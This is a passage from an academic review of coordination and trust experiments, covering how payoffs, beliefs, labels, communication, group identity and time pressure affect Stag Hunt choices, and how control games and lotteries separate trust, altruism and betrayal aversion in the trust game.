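| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Payoff dominance favours stag in every row, so it cannot explain why the last column ranges from 9 to 97 percent. Risk dominance favours stag wherever the threshold is below 0.5, yet only 40 percent hunted stag in the game with a threshold of 0.47. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a coordination game in which both criteria favour the same option, but only half the players chose it.

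The row with a threshold of 0.80 is also odd. More people hunted stag there than in two games with much lower thresholds, so something besides the threshold must matter. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) had already looked for another factor by comparing three games that all had a threshold of 0.8. With payoffs rescaled so that a shared stag pays 15 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, two hare hunters got 4 each in one game, 6.7 in another and 13.3 in the third. According to Bosworth (2011), in *Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, players coordinated on stag more often when it paid much more than hare.

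The optimization premium and relative riskiness also changed along with that gap. The optimization premium is the total a player stands to lose by failing to match her partner. Relative riskiness is the spread between hare's two possible payoffs divided by the spread between stag's. Dubois and colleagues separated the two in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. Raising the premium while holding relative riskiness constant had no effect on choices, but making hare relatively safer while holding the premium constant led many more players to choose hare.

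Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, describes two games from a 2022 experiment by Kendall that have the same threshold (0.54), premium and relative riskiness. With payoffs rescaled in the same way, two players who both hunted hare got 13.9 each in one game and 2.3 each in the other. In the game with the higher hare payoff, 64 percent of players hunted stag in the first round and 50 percent in the 75th. In the other game, 81 percent hunted stag in the first round and 88 percent in the 75th.

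Silva proposes a measure called relative salience to capture this, which compares how attractive stag looks because of its payoff with how attractive hare looks because of its safety. Payoffs are rescaled so that a shared stag pays 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. On this scale, each of two hare hunters gets *a* and a lone hare hunter gets *b*. The salience of stag is e/(e + e^*a*), that of hare is e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^(1 − *b*)), and relative salience is the first divided by the second. In the 15/10/0 game, *a* and *b* are both two thirds and relative salience is exactly 1, so stag and hare are equally salient.

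Silva tested relative salience on ten experiments with 33 games and about 2,500 players. Roughly 61 percent of players hunted stag in the first round and 37 percent in the last. Relative salience predicted final choices better than the threshold, the premium or relative riskiness. On average, a majority kept hunting stag only where relative salience was above about 1.15, and most players soon turned to hare where it was below 1. Payoff dominance therefore predicts play fairly well when a shared stag pays much more than a shared hare and hare is not much safer, but risk dominance predicts it better when the two equilibria pay nearly the same, especially after many rounds.

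Concern for the partner would produce a similar difference between Kendall's two games, so salience is not the only possible explanation. Hunting stag raised a hare-hunting partner's payoff from 2.3 to 13.0 when hares were poor, but cut it from 13.9 to 3.2 when hares were good. Someone who values her partner's money at a fifth of her own therefore has a threshold of 0.52 with good hares and only 0.03 with poor ones. The same motive could explain the odd row in the table, where a lone stag hunter raised her partner's payoff from 60 to 85. Silva tested an extreme form of altruism, in which players pick whichever option gives the partner more in total, and it failed to predict choices. A milder concern is harder to rule out. The 15/10/0 game avoids this complication, since a hare hunter there gets 10 whatever the partner does.

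Changing the level of payoffs brings in another motive, loss avoidance. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change the threshold, but it can make hunting hare a certain loss. If 12 is subtracted from every payoff in the running example, hunters who share a stag gain 3, a hare hunter loses 2 and a lone stag hunter loses 12. Rydval and Ortmann (2005), in *Loss avoidance as selection principle*, found that money-losing outcomes moved players towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, though not strongly. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda, in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, compared three games that differed only in payoff level. Differences in play were hard to detect in the first round and grew later, in the direction that loss avoidance predicts.

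*Loss avoidance during social interactions* reports seven experiments with the Stag Hunt and two other games. People cooperated more when cooperating avoided a loss and defected more when defecting did, but there was no consistent evidence that they tried to make losses smaller. A player may therefore hunt stag to avoid a loss, without trusting her partner more. She may also expect her partner to want to avoid the loss, in which case her belief about what her partner will do has changed too.

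### Playing several different games

Most of these experiments repeat one game, so players can learn from earlier rounds. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) made that harder by changing the payoffs and the names of the options every round. Players could not just keep choosing A and had to find a principle that worked in all the games. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2014), they most often adopted payoff dominance. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) replicated this, finding that when a convention emerged across similar Stag Hunts, it was to hunt stag.

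In two of the games that Dal Bó and colleagues studied, students who played just one game per round hunted stag much more often than those who played 16 at once, even in a game where the threshold was 0.62. The same payoffs can produce quite different behaviour in different settings, which is a reason for caution when comparing stag rates across experiments.

Duffy and Fehr asked whether cooperation in a Stag Hunt carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their 140 students played in groups of ten, with random partners and a five-in-six chance of another round with the same payoffs. Two cooperators got 20 each, two defectors got 10 each, and a lone cooperator got nothing. A lone defector got 10 or 15 in the Stag Hunt and 25 or 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, then 30 of the other, then went back to the first.

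Groups often reached full cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but it never survived the change to a Prisoner's Dilemma. If hunting stag together had taught players that cooperating was right, more of it would probably have lasted once they could gain by defecting. But players' expectations of each other also changed, so a conditional norm could have lapsed because they no longer thought others would follow it.

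### Attitudes to risk

If caution keeps people from hunting stag, their attitudes to risk should predict their choices, but there is little evidence that they do. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some players in chances at a $35 prize, with each point worth a one percent chance. A player who will end up with either $35 or nothing should maximise her chance of winning, however much she dislikes monetary risk. In the first round, these players' rate of stag hunting differed from that of players paid in money in three of the 16 games. By the last round, it differed in none. This procedure should not remove betrayal aversion, because a player can resent being let down whatever the prize.

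Questionnaires about risk-taking give mixed results. Bosworth asked 80 Pittsburgh undergraduates about their financial risk-taking before they played a game with payoffs of 7 for a shared stag, 5 for a hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter. Their answers were almost unrelated to their first choice, and over ten rounds the self-described risk-takers hunted stag slightly less often. In Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, people who were more willing to take risks hunted stag about ten percentage points more often. That estimate is less certain than it looks, because each person made four choices that were probably related.

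### What players expect of each other

Bosworth also asked players, after their first choice but before they learned its result, how many of the other 19 people in the room had hunted stag. An exact answer earned $3 and a near miss $1.50. People who expected more stag hunters were much more likely to have hunted stag themselves (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Those who said that most people can be trusted also hunted stag more often over the ten rounds. However, players' answers about trust were unrelated to their guesses about the others in the room, so it is unclear whether general trust led people to hunt stag by making them expect others to do so.

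A correlation of this kind does not show that beliefs affect choices. A person who has just hunted stag may assume that others think as she does, or may adjust her guess about them to justify her choice. To test whether beliefs affect choices, an experimenter has to change the beliefs.

Jansson and Eriksson changed players' beliefs by telling them how trusting their partners were. In their first experiment, students at Stockholm University rated four statements such as "Most people are basically honest". The experimenters split each session at the median score, labelling one half "high trusters" and the other "low trusters", and arbitrarily assigned students who scored exactly at the median. The analysis covers 234 students. They played a series of single games for 150, 100 and 0 kronor, each with a different anonymous partner, and learned no results until the end. One randomly chosen game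 determined their pay.

The label describes whether a person trusts others, not whether others can trust that person. In a Stag Hunt the two are connected, because a partner who expects cooperation has a good reason to hunt stag himself. Jansson and Eriksson use the term "second-order trust" for a player's reliance on her partner's trust in her. Third-order trust adds a step. If a player's partner knows she is labeled a "high truster", he should expect her to hunt stag and therefore do so himself. She can then hunt stag with more confidence, even if she isn't a trusting person.

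To separate these effects, the experimenters varied which labels each player knew and told players what their partners knew. The percentages are the shares of players who hunted stag.

| Information | Partner's label | Player labelled "low" | Player labelled "high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player knows any label | unknown | 39% | 50% |
| Each knows only the other's label | low | 35% | 29% |
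| | high | 54% | 68% |
| Both know both labels | low | 22% | 34% |
| | high | 37% | 61% |
| Both know the player's label, only the partner knows the partner's | unknown | 34% | 61% |
| Both know the partner's label, only the player knows her own | low | 31% | 34% |
| | high | 63% | 65% |

When players knew their partner's label, they hunted stag an average of 58 percent of the time with high trusters and 31 percent with low trusters. When both players knew a player's own label, high trusters hunted stag 52 percent of the time and low trusters 31 percent. When the partner did not know the player's label, or the player could not tell what the partner knew about it, the rates were closer, at 49 percent for high trusters and 43 percent for low trusters. A player's own general trust therefore mattered little compared with what the player thought the partner believed about it.

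Players labelled high trusters really were more trusting, so they might have hunted stag more because of that trust rather than their label. Comparing the same people before and after their own label became common knowledge gave only weak evidence that this knowledge changed their behaviour.

In the second experiment, Jansson and Eriksson gave 104 students the labels "low truster" and "high truster", told them truthfully that the labels were arbitrary, and had everybody play once under each. With no labels, 56 percent hunted stag. When both players knew a player's own label, that player hunted stag 25 percent of the time as a "low truster" and 59 percent as a "high truster". When both knew the partner's label, players hunted stag 27 percent of the time with "low trusters" and 67 percent with "high trusters". The results were similar for the first label each person received, so they do not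 depend on people comparing the two.

These labels carried no information about anyone's character. They worked because players treated "high" as a cue for stag and "low" as a cue for hare, and expected others to do the same. Jansson and Eriksson note that their experiments leave open whether the labels have to mention trust. Two labels unrelated to cooperation, such as colours, might have had the same effect.

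### Why the label effect fits several motives

The experiment is strong evidence that stag hunting depends on beliefs about the partner, as Skyrms claimed. It is weaker evidence about why people act on those beliefs. If a "high" label raises a player's estimate of the chance that her partner hunts stag from 0.4 to 0.7, she switches to stag whether her threshold is the selfish two thirds or has been lowered to 0.444 by altruism or a conditional norm. Jansson and Eriksson acknowledge this for altruism, remarking that concern for the partner would only change how much trust is enough.

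The label may also have changed more than the player's estimate of what her partner would do. A player who hears that her partner trusts people may feel bad about disappointing him, which would be a moral reason to hunt stag. This is less likely because the labels were arbitrary and nobody had shown any real trust, but a player could still think that her partner now expected her to hunt stag.

The results limit how many people could have been acting from an unconditional duty. Someone who hunts stag whatever the partner does would have done so under every label. In the second experiment, only about a quarter hunted stag in the least favourable conditions, so no more than that could have been following such a rule. Some of them may instead have misunderstood the game or been hopeful about their partners.

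The payoffs also give a reason to doubt that everyone was both selfish and well informed. In the second experiment, partners labelled "high" hunted stag 59 percent of the time when both players knew their label. Hunting stag with them therefore earned 88.5 kronor on average, while hunting hare always earned 100. Yet 67 percent of players hunted stag. They may have overestimated their partners, enjoyed the gamble, or been willing to accept lower odds because of altruism or a norm. Choosing between these explanations would require each player's estimate of how likely the partner was to hunt stag, which Jansson and Eriksson did not ask for.

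### Communication

The simplest way to change a partner's beliefs is to talk to him. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a promise to hunt stag might give the listener no information. In his example, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player who intends to hunt hare earns 8 if she persuades her partner to hunt stag and 7 if she fails, so she will say "stag". A player who intends to hunt stag will say the same. The promise should therefore not change the listener's beliefs, and he should hunt stag only if he was already at least 87.5 percent sure that his partner would.

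Aumann's argument applies only if the hare hunter gains when her partner hunts stag. In the 15/10/0 game she gets 10 either way, so she has no reason to mislead her partner, and even a slight preference for honesty would make her message informative. But the message helps only if it raises her partner's confidence that she will hunt stag above the threshold, which is still two thirds.

In practice, communication helps players coordinate. Jansson and Eriksson cite experiments by Clark and colleagues (2001) and Cooper and colleagues (1994) in which two-way communication made stag hunting more likely. Bosworth, summarising a 2007 survey by Devetag and Ortmann, reports that coordination improves with cheap talk (free, non-binding messages) and with richer communication. Charness (2000) found that players coordinate better when they send a message before choosing than when they choose first and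 send it afterwards. This fits the concern behind Aumann's objection, since someone who has already chosen hare can only gain by saying "stag".

The reason talking helps is less clear. It could make players more confident that their partner will hunt stag, which is the explanation based on trust. It could also create an obligation, because a player who said "stag" would break her word by hunting hare. Jansson and Eriksson mention evidence from a different game, in which one player could gain by letting the other down. Promises increased cooperation in that game, and Vanberg (2008) suggests that this was because people preferred to keep their promises, not directly because of what they thought others expected of them. If the same holds in the Stag Hunt, part of the effect of communication is moral. Jansson and Eriksson add that conversation may make two strangers feel that they belong to the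 same group.

### Group membership

Belonging to the same group can increase stag hunting even when the group means very little. Imagawa et al. (2026) asked people in Japan to choose between paintings and told them all that they belonged to the "Klee group". The 287 participants in the final sample then played three Stag Hunts, in which hunting stag together paid 200 yen, hunting hare paid 100 and hunting stag alone paid nothing. One partner was supposedly from the Klee group, one from a "Kandinsky group", and one from a group unknown to the participants. After each choice, participants guessed what the partner would do.

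| Partner | Player hunted stag | Player expected the partner to hunt stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same group | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Other group | 66% | 67% |

To test whether participants hunted stag more with their own group because they cared more about its members, Imagawa et al. had them divide money between themselves and each kind of partner. Differences in expectations strongly predicted who favoured the in-group when hunting stag, even after the researchers controlled for generosity. Differences in generosity did not predict this favouritism.

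The payoffs set the threshold at one half, so a selfish player hunts stag exactly when she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do so, and a yes-or-no guess measures this belief. If many people had hunted stag from altruism or duty, stag hunters would probably have outnumbered the people who expected their partners to hunt stag, but they did not in any of the three conditions. A few altruists may still have gone unnoticed if about as many cautious players hunted hare despite expecting stag. Imagawa et al. also caution against inferring causation, because participants made their guesses after choosing.

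Imagawa et al. had expected people to treat outsiders and unclassified strangers alike, so the lower rate with the other group surprised them. They think it may be a chance result. Group loyalty also does not fully explain the effect of the trust labels. In Jansson and Eriksson's experiments, people labelled "low trusters" hunted stag more with "high trusters" than with others who shared their label, as the belief explanation predicts.

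### Time pressure

If people hunt stag out of habit or because it feels right, they might do it more when they have no time to calculate. Belloc and colleagues tested this with 185 students in Rome, who played four Stag Hunts with thresholds between 0.625 and 0.875, without feedback between games. One group had ten seconds for each choice and the other had unlimited time. The students under time pressure hunted stag 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others.

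The comparison leaves out 29 choices that came too late, about 8 percent of those made under time pressure. If all 29 had been hare, the stag rate under pressure would still have been about 58 percent. Belloc and colleagues report that their conclusions do not depend on leaving these choices out, though the estimated ten-point effect is not very precise in a sample of this size.

Belloc and colleagues interpret the result using the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that quick decisions follow whatever has usually worked in daily life. On this view, people who decide quickly choose stag because cooperating normally works for them, while people who deliberate notice that their partner is a stranger they will never meet again. They conclude that stag may be the "ruling social norm" in everyday situations of this kind. They use the term for a convention, though, and a person can follow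 a convention without thinking it wrong to do otherwise.

An apparent habit of cooperating could equally be a habit of expecting others to cooperate, or hurried players may look only at the largest number on the screen. Belloc and colleagues did not ask players what they expected their partners to do, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure made players more confident that their partners would cooperate or made them willing to cooperate with less confidence.

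## Adults in the trust game compared with control games

An investor in the trust game may send money out of trust, generosity or both. Experimenters try to separate these motives with control games, versions of the trust game that each remove one possible motive. If investors send less when the trustee cannot return anything, the difference suggests how much they send in the trust game in the hope of a return.

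### The original experiment

Berg and colleagues ran the game with 32 pairs of students at the University of Minnesota. Contrary to the prediction for selfish players, 30 of the 32 investors sent money, five of them sent all $10, and the average was $5.16. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) reports that trustees returned an average of $4.66, so investors lost an average of 50 cents. Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

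Investors do not seem to have sent money merely because they didn't realise how many trustees would keep it. In a second version, Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a summary of the first results. Investors still sent $5.36 on average, and trustees returned $6.46, although the evidence that trustees were more generous than in the first version was weak. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing later changed how the experimenters presented the information and used a questionnaire to make investors think strategically. To their surprise, none of these changes reduced the amount sent.

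Investors therefore seem to send money deliberately, but they may do so out of altruism or a wish to increase the total payoff rather than trust. Altruism could also explain why trustees return money. Cox argued that the original experiment could not distinguish these motives, and designed two control games that could.

### Cox's three games

Cox counts sending money as trust only if the investor would be worse off by her own standards if the trustee kept too much of it. Suppose she would give a stranger $4 even if he could return nothing. By sending $4 in the trust game, she risks nothing she minds losing. If she sends $7 instead, she would regret the extra $3 if nothing came back, so she must be relying on the trustee to return some money. Cox therefore tests for trust by checking whether a person sends more when the trustee can return money than when he cannot. Similarly, a trustee shows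 reciprocity if he returns more to an investor who chose to send him money than to one who had no choice.

EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes the experiment that Cox published in 2004. Different people played each of the three games.

Game A was the ordinary trust game, in which investors chose how much of their $10 to send and the experimenters tripled it. Game B was the same, except that the trustees could not return anything. Cox measured trust by subtracting the average amount sent in game B from the average sent in game A.

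In game C, the investors made no decision. Cox gave each investor the amount that an investor in game A had kept, and gave the trustee $10 plus the tripled amount that the corresponding trustee in game A had received. The trustee then decided how much to give the investor. He could see from a table that investors had less when trustees had more, but he did not know that earlier players had determined the amounts. He therefore had no kindness from the investor to repay. Cox measured reciprocity as the average amount returned in game A minus the average amount returned in game C.

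In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) repeated the experiment with American workers on Amazon's website for small online jobs, who each started with $1 instead of $10. Ashraf et al. report that investors in Cox's game B sent 36 percent of their money.

| Average amount | Cox (2004) | Mayo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
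| Sent in game A | $5.97 | $0.62 |
| Sent in game B | about $3.60 | $0.36 |
| Returned in game A | $4.94 | $0.63 |
| Returned in game C | $2.06 | $0.54 |

In Cox's experiment, investors sent about $2.40 more in game A, where the trustee could return money, than in game B, where the trustee could not. This difference was 40 percent of what they sent in game A. Generosity was also common, since 19 of the 30 investors in game B sent something. Trustees returned $2.88 more when the investor had chosen to send the money, a difference equal to 58 percent of what they returned in game A. Cox concluded that investors showed trust and trustees showed reciprocity, and that both also cared about the other player's payoff.

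The result for investors did not appear in the early data that Cox reported in 2000. Investors sent $6.00 in game A and $5.81 in game B, a difference small enough to be chance. Trustees returned $7.17 in game A and $5.10 in game C, so the experiment found evidence of reciprocity but not of trust.

### The replications online

In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) ran online replications of the three games with people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Investors again sent less when the trustee could not return anything. But trustees who had received money automatically did not return significantly less than trustees whose investors had chosen to send it, so the replications found no clear distinction between reciprocity and concern for the other player's payoff.

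Mayo and colleagues had found the same pattern. With the stakes put on the same scale, their investors behaved very much like Cox's. Their trustees returned only 9 cents more in game A than in game C, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with 32 pairs in each game, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Given how much the returns varied, the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 40 cents, which is more than Cox's difference of 29 cents on this scale.

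The online result differs from Cox's mainly because trustees gave more in the control game. In game A, online trustees returned 34 percent of the money they received, compared with 28 percent in Cox's laboratory. In game C, the control, they gave the investor 29 percent, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Because the online trustees were so much more generous towards investors who had done nothing for them, the difference between the games that could be attributed to reciprocity was small.

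Mayo and colleagues examined whether the way people take part online could explain why only the game B result had replicated. About half of those who began the experiment dropped out, but the pattern was similar in games B and C. Differences in how well people understood the instructions did not explain the result either. After allowing for how long trustees had waited and how quickly they decided, Mayo and colleagues found weak evidence of reciprocity.

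Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, suggest that evidence of reciprocity may depend on how unequal the players are when the trustee decides. If an investor sends $2, she has $8 left and the trustee has $16. If she sends $10, she has nothing and he has $40. A trustee who dislikes inequality would return $4 in the first case and $20 in the second, even if he felt no gratitude. Di Bartolomeo and Papa had players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation, which let them account for the initial inequality. When they did, they found evidence of reciprocity.

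They also asked investors what they expected to gain, and compared the answers with what investors did. This is a useful check on Cox's measure of trust, because people who send more in game A out of trust in the trustee should expect to get something back.

### Relying on a person instead of a lottery

Even an investor who expects a return may send little in game A because of risk aversion or betrayal aversion. Game B removes the gamble, so comparing the two games cannot show how much each aversion matters.

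Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, separated them by comparing a trustee with a lottery. An investor could take a sure $10 or choose a risky option that paid her $15 or $8. The experiment had three versions, with different people in each:

- In the **decision problem**, a lottery determined her payoff, and nobody else was involved.
- In the **risky dictator game**, a lottery also determined a second person's payoff. That person got $10 if she took the sure amount, $15 if she won, and $22 if she lost.
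- In the **trust game**, the payoffs were the same as in the risky dictator game, but the second person chose between the $15 and $22 outcomes.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked investors for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the risk, rather than telling them the odds and asking them to choose. This measures the threshold belief directly. An investor who cares only about her average earnings should answer 2/7, or about 0.29, since she risks losing $2 to gain $5.

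The true chance was either already fixed or depended on trustees who did not know what investors had asked for. An investor took the risk if the true chance was at least as high as the minimum she had asked for, and otherwise got the sure $10. She therefore had no reason to exaggerate. If she would accept a chance of 0.3 but asked for 0.5, and the true chance was 0.4, she would miss a gamble she wanted to take. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 trustees (29 percent) chose to share, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser used the same chance for the lotteries.

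| Version | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision problem | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky dictator game | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Results in the first two versions did not differ significantly, so having a second person's payoff at stake made little difference on average. Some people may still have cared about that payoff, since 28 percent of those in the risky dictator game accepted odds that would lose them money on average. Investors asked for a much higher chance of a good outcome when the other person made the decision, although the possible payoffs were the same.

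Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this gap to betrayal aversion. For an investor who otherwise cares only about average earnings, a threshold of 0.54 implies that being betrayed feels as bad as losing nearly $4 on top of the $2 she actually loses.

### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment measured what chance people would accept, not how they would feel about each outcome, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that other feelings could produce the same gap. Investors may dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, putting a stranger in an awkward position, or owing their gains to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal aversion because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked. That is good evidence that people resent betrayal, but it does not show that they foresee this resentment when deciding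 whether to trust.

The gap extends beyond students in Boston. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran similar comparisons in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People generally asked for better odds when another person determined the outcome.

A more serious objection is that a lottery can have known odds, but nobody can tell an investor the exact chance that a particular stranger is honest. *Trust as a Decision under Ambiguity* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2019) treats trusting as a choice with unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. Many people respond differently to known and unknown odds even when nobody can betray them.

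Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method seems to avoid this problem, because investors report what chance they would accept, not what chance they think they have. But the same three economists argue in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (2020) that attitudes to ambiguity can still affect the answers. They use the term "social ambiguity" for the part of uncertainty about other people that does not depend on playing a game against them. In their experiment, social ambiguity could explain the results without betrayal aversion.

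The low break-even chance in the original experiment may also have enlarged the gap. An investor who finds it hard to put a number on a stranger's honesty might say 0.5, which was the median answer in the trust game. That answer looks like a demand for better odds only because the break-even chance was 0.29. If the payoffs put the break-even chance at 0.7, the same answer would look like a willingness to accept worse odds, while someone averse to betrayal would still ask for more than 0.7.

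Other evidence supports betrayal aversion. *What you don't know won't hurt you* acknowledges that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains, could have contributed to the earlier results. Its experiment therefore varied how the uncertainty about the partner was resolved, and still found a substantial effect of betrayal aversion. The cause of the original gap remains disputed, but there is reason to think betrayal aversion is part of it.

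If people do fear betrayal, they do not seem to fear it more from outsiders. *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) tested people shortly after they were randomly assigned to social groups, and again seven months later. At both times, their aversion to being betrayed did not differ between members of their own group and outsiders. This fits the Japanese Stag Hunt experiment, in which people favoured their own group because they expected more cooperation from it.

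### Expectations, kindness and risk

Ashraf et al. instead had the same people play several games. Their 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States could each send part of 100 currency units, worth $100 in the United States. Each student played a trust game, a triple dictator game like Cox's game B, and an ordinary dictator game, in which the experimenters did not triple the money. The students also chose between lotteries and sure amounts. To make the large stakes affordable, the experimenters paid only a few randomly chosen people for their decisions.

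On average, investors sent 45 units in the trust game, while the students gave 24 in the triple dictator game. Of the investors who sent money, only 36 percent expected to get back more than they sent, while 26 percent expected to break even and 38 percent expected a loss. Investors who expected a loss may still have trusted the trustee to return something, which lowers the cost of being generous. For example, an investor who sends 100 units and expects 80 back is giving up 20 so that the trustee can keep 220.

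Expectations explained much more of the variation in how much investors sent than generosity did. Background characteristics and attitudes to risk accounted for 15 percent of this variation. Adding the share that investors expected back raised this to 58 percent, while adding only what they gave in the triple dictator game raised it to 31 percent. Adding both raised it to 62 percent. Investors sent about 10 more units for each ten-point increase in the share they expected back, and about 4 more for each 10 extra units they gave in the triple dictator game.

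These figures probably overstate how much expectations affect the decision to send. Investors reported their expectations along with their choices and got no reward for accuracy, so their choices may have shaped their expectations, as in Bosworth's Stag Hunt. Trustees also returned a larger share of larger amounts, so an investor who sent a lot for some other reason had grounds to expect a larger share back.

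For trustees, generosity mattered more than reciprocity. Trustees who received the maximum of 300 units returned a share about 15 percentage points larger than those who received very little. Either rewarding trust or wanting equal payoffs can produce this pattern. If an investor sends 25 of her 100 units, she keeps 75 and the trustee receives 75, so an egalitarian trustee returns nothing. If she sends all 100, he has to return half of the 300 to make their payoffs equal. Ashraf et al. estimated how much each trustee would return if he wanted the same division as in the ordinary dictator game. After they allowed for this, the amount received no longer had a clear effect on the share returned.

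The students' lottery choices were not clearly related to how much they sent in the trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe similarly mixed results elsewhere. Eckel and Wilson found that people who described themselves as thrill-seekers made different trust decisions, but that choices between financial gambles did not predict trust. These results are weaker evidence against the importance of risk than they may appear, because a few lottery choices measure a person's caution only roughly, and people may be more cautious about strangers than about lotteries.

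Changing the payoffs gives clearer results. When Snijders and Keren did this in a trust game in 1998, the threshold belief strongly affected whether investors trusted, as it does in the Stag Hunt. Investors also responded to how much the trustee stood to gain by keeping the money. A larger gain does not change the investor's possible payoffs, but it gives her a reason to expect less honesty.

Separating risk from trust is still an open problem, which Chetty, Hofmeyr and colleagues returned to in 2021 in *The Trust Game Does Not (Only) Measure Trust*. The amount investors send is not a pure measure of what they expect to get back, because it also depends on how cautious they are. A willingness to trust is also not always a calculation about risk. In *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) consider whether people trust on principle, because they feel they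 ought to.

### What subtraction assumes

Researchers often describe the difference in behaviour between two games as the part that a motive explains. On that reading, trust accounted for 40 percent of what Cox's investors sent. This is correct only if trust contributes the same amount whether or not an investor is also generous.

The effects of trust and altruism on the amount sent don't have to add up, as the simplified trust game shows. Suppose an investor values the trustee's money a fifth as much as her own and thinks he has a 40 percent chance of returning 15. Sending 10 is worth 10.8 to her, which is more than keeping it, so she sends it. If he cannot return anything, sending is worth only 6, and she keeps her money. Subtracting the amount sent in the control game from the amount sent in the trust game would therefore attribute the whole 10 to trust. But a selfish investor with the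 same expectation would also keep the money, because her average return would be only 6. The first investor needs both motives to send anything, so there is no correct way to divide the 10 between them.

Suppose another investor values money for the trustee two fifths as much as money for herself and is 90 percent sure that he will return 15. She sends the 10 in both games, so subtracting the amount sent in the control game leaves nothing to attribute to trust. But she expects enough back that she would have sent the money in the trust game even if she were completely selfish.

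Cox's test can still show that trust is present. If someone sends more when the trustee can return money, she is relying on him for something, whether or not the extra amount is a meaningful share of the total. The test works best when the same person plays both games. Cox compared averages across different people, which can hide opposite responses. In Ashraf et al.'s experiment, 24 investors sent less in the trust game than in the triple dictator game. If the difference between the games measured trust, these investors would have had negative trust. Betrayal aversion may explain their choices, since a trustee who cannot return a gift cannot betray the giver by keeping it.

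Having the same people play both games creates a problem because the order can affect how much they send. Investors in that experiment sent 37 units in the trust game if they had played the dictator games first, but 52 if they played the trust game first. Giving money away may have made them see the trust game as another occasion for charity, or feel that they had already been generous enough. They also expected a slightly smaller share back when they had played the dictator games first, though that difference could be due to chance.

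Subtraction also assumes that the control game removes one motive and changes nothing else. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked people how they perceived the two games. People perceived the same game quite differently, and their perceptions depended on the order in which they played the games. When the trustee has no choice to make, the investor may therefore see the transfer as a gift rather than an investment, and may follow different ideas about how much it is proper to send.

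The trustee's control game raises a similar difficulty. In game C, he may see the investor as unlucky and think it fair to share. In game A, he may see her as someone who took a risk and has only herself to blame, or as someone whose confidence he ought to honour. If many trustees share out of fairness in game C and blame the investor in game A, they could return as much in game C as in game A even though being trusted matters to them.

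Moral norms can affect behaviour in all of Cox's games. Cox models reciprocity as a social norm that an investor's trusting action can trigger in the trustee, so the difference between games A and C may measure a conditional norm. Trustees may give money in game C out of altruism or because of a norm of sharing that applies whatever the investor did. Investors may send money in game B because they think people ought to be generous. Comparing the games can show that investors respond to the chance of a return, but it cannot show how much of the remaining generosity comes from moral norms.

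## What adults judge to be morally required

Researchers can study moral duty more directly than control games allow by asking people what is right, asking whom they would punish, or changing which option looks right. This work suggests that moral conviction explains little of what players do in the Stag Hunt. In the trust game, people clearly condemn a trustee who keeps everything, but researchers disagree about whether investors feel a duty to send money.

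### The Trade-Off Game

*Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018) uses a Trade-Off Game in which one person chooses between an equal division of money and an efficient one, which has a larger total. Labels on the choices present the equal division as morally right to some participants and the efficient one as right to others. Only the wording differs between the two groups, so people who care only about payoffs should ignore the labels.

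The participants also played a dictator game or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who had chosen the option labelled as moral were much more generous and cooperative in these games, whichever division had carried the label. Capraro and Rand concluded that such behaviour comes from a general wish to do what is morally right, not from a preference for equality or efficiency.

Tappin and Capraro argued in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (2018) that the original design mixed efficiency with self-interest. In their improved version, the chooser earns 13 cents either way. The equal division also gives 13 cents to each of two other people, while the efficient division gives one of them 23 cents and the other 13. Capraro and colleagues used this version in their Stag Hunt study. Half the participants chose between being "generous" (the efficient division) and "ungenerous", and the rest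 chose between being "fair" (the equal division) and "unfair". The labels had a large effect. When the efficient division was called "generous", 83 percent chose it, compared with 37.5 percent when it was called "unfair".

### Stag hunting and the efficient division

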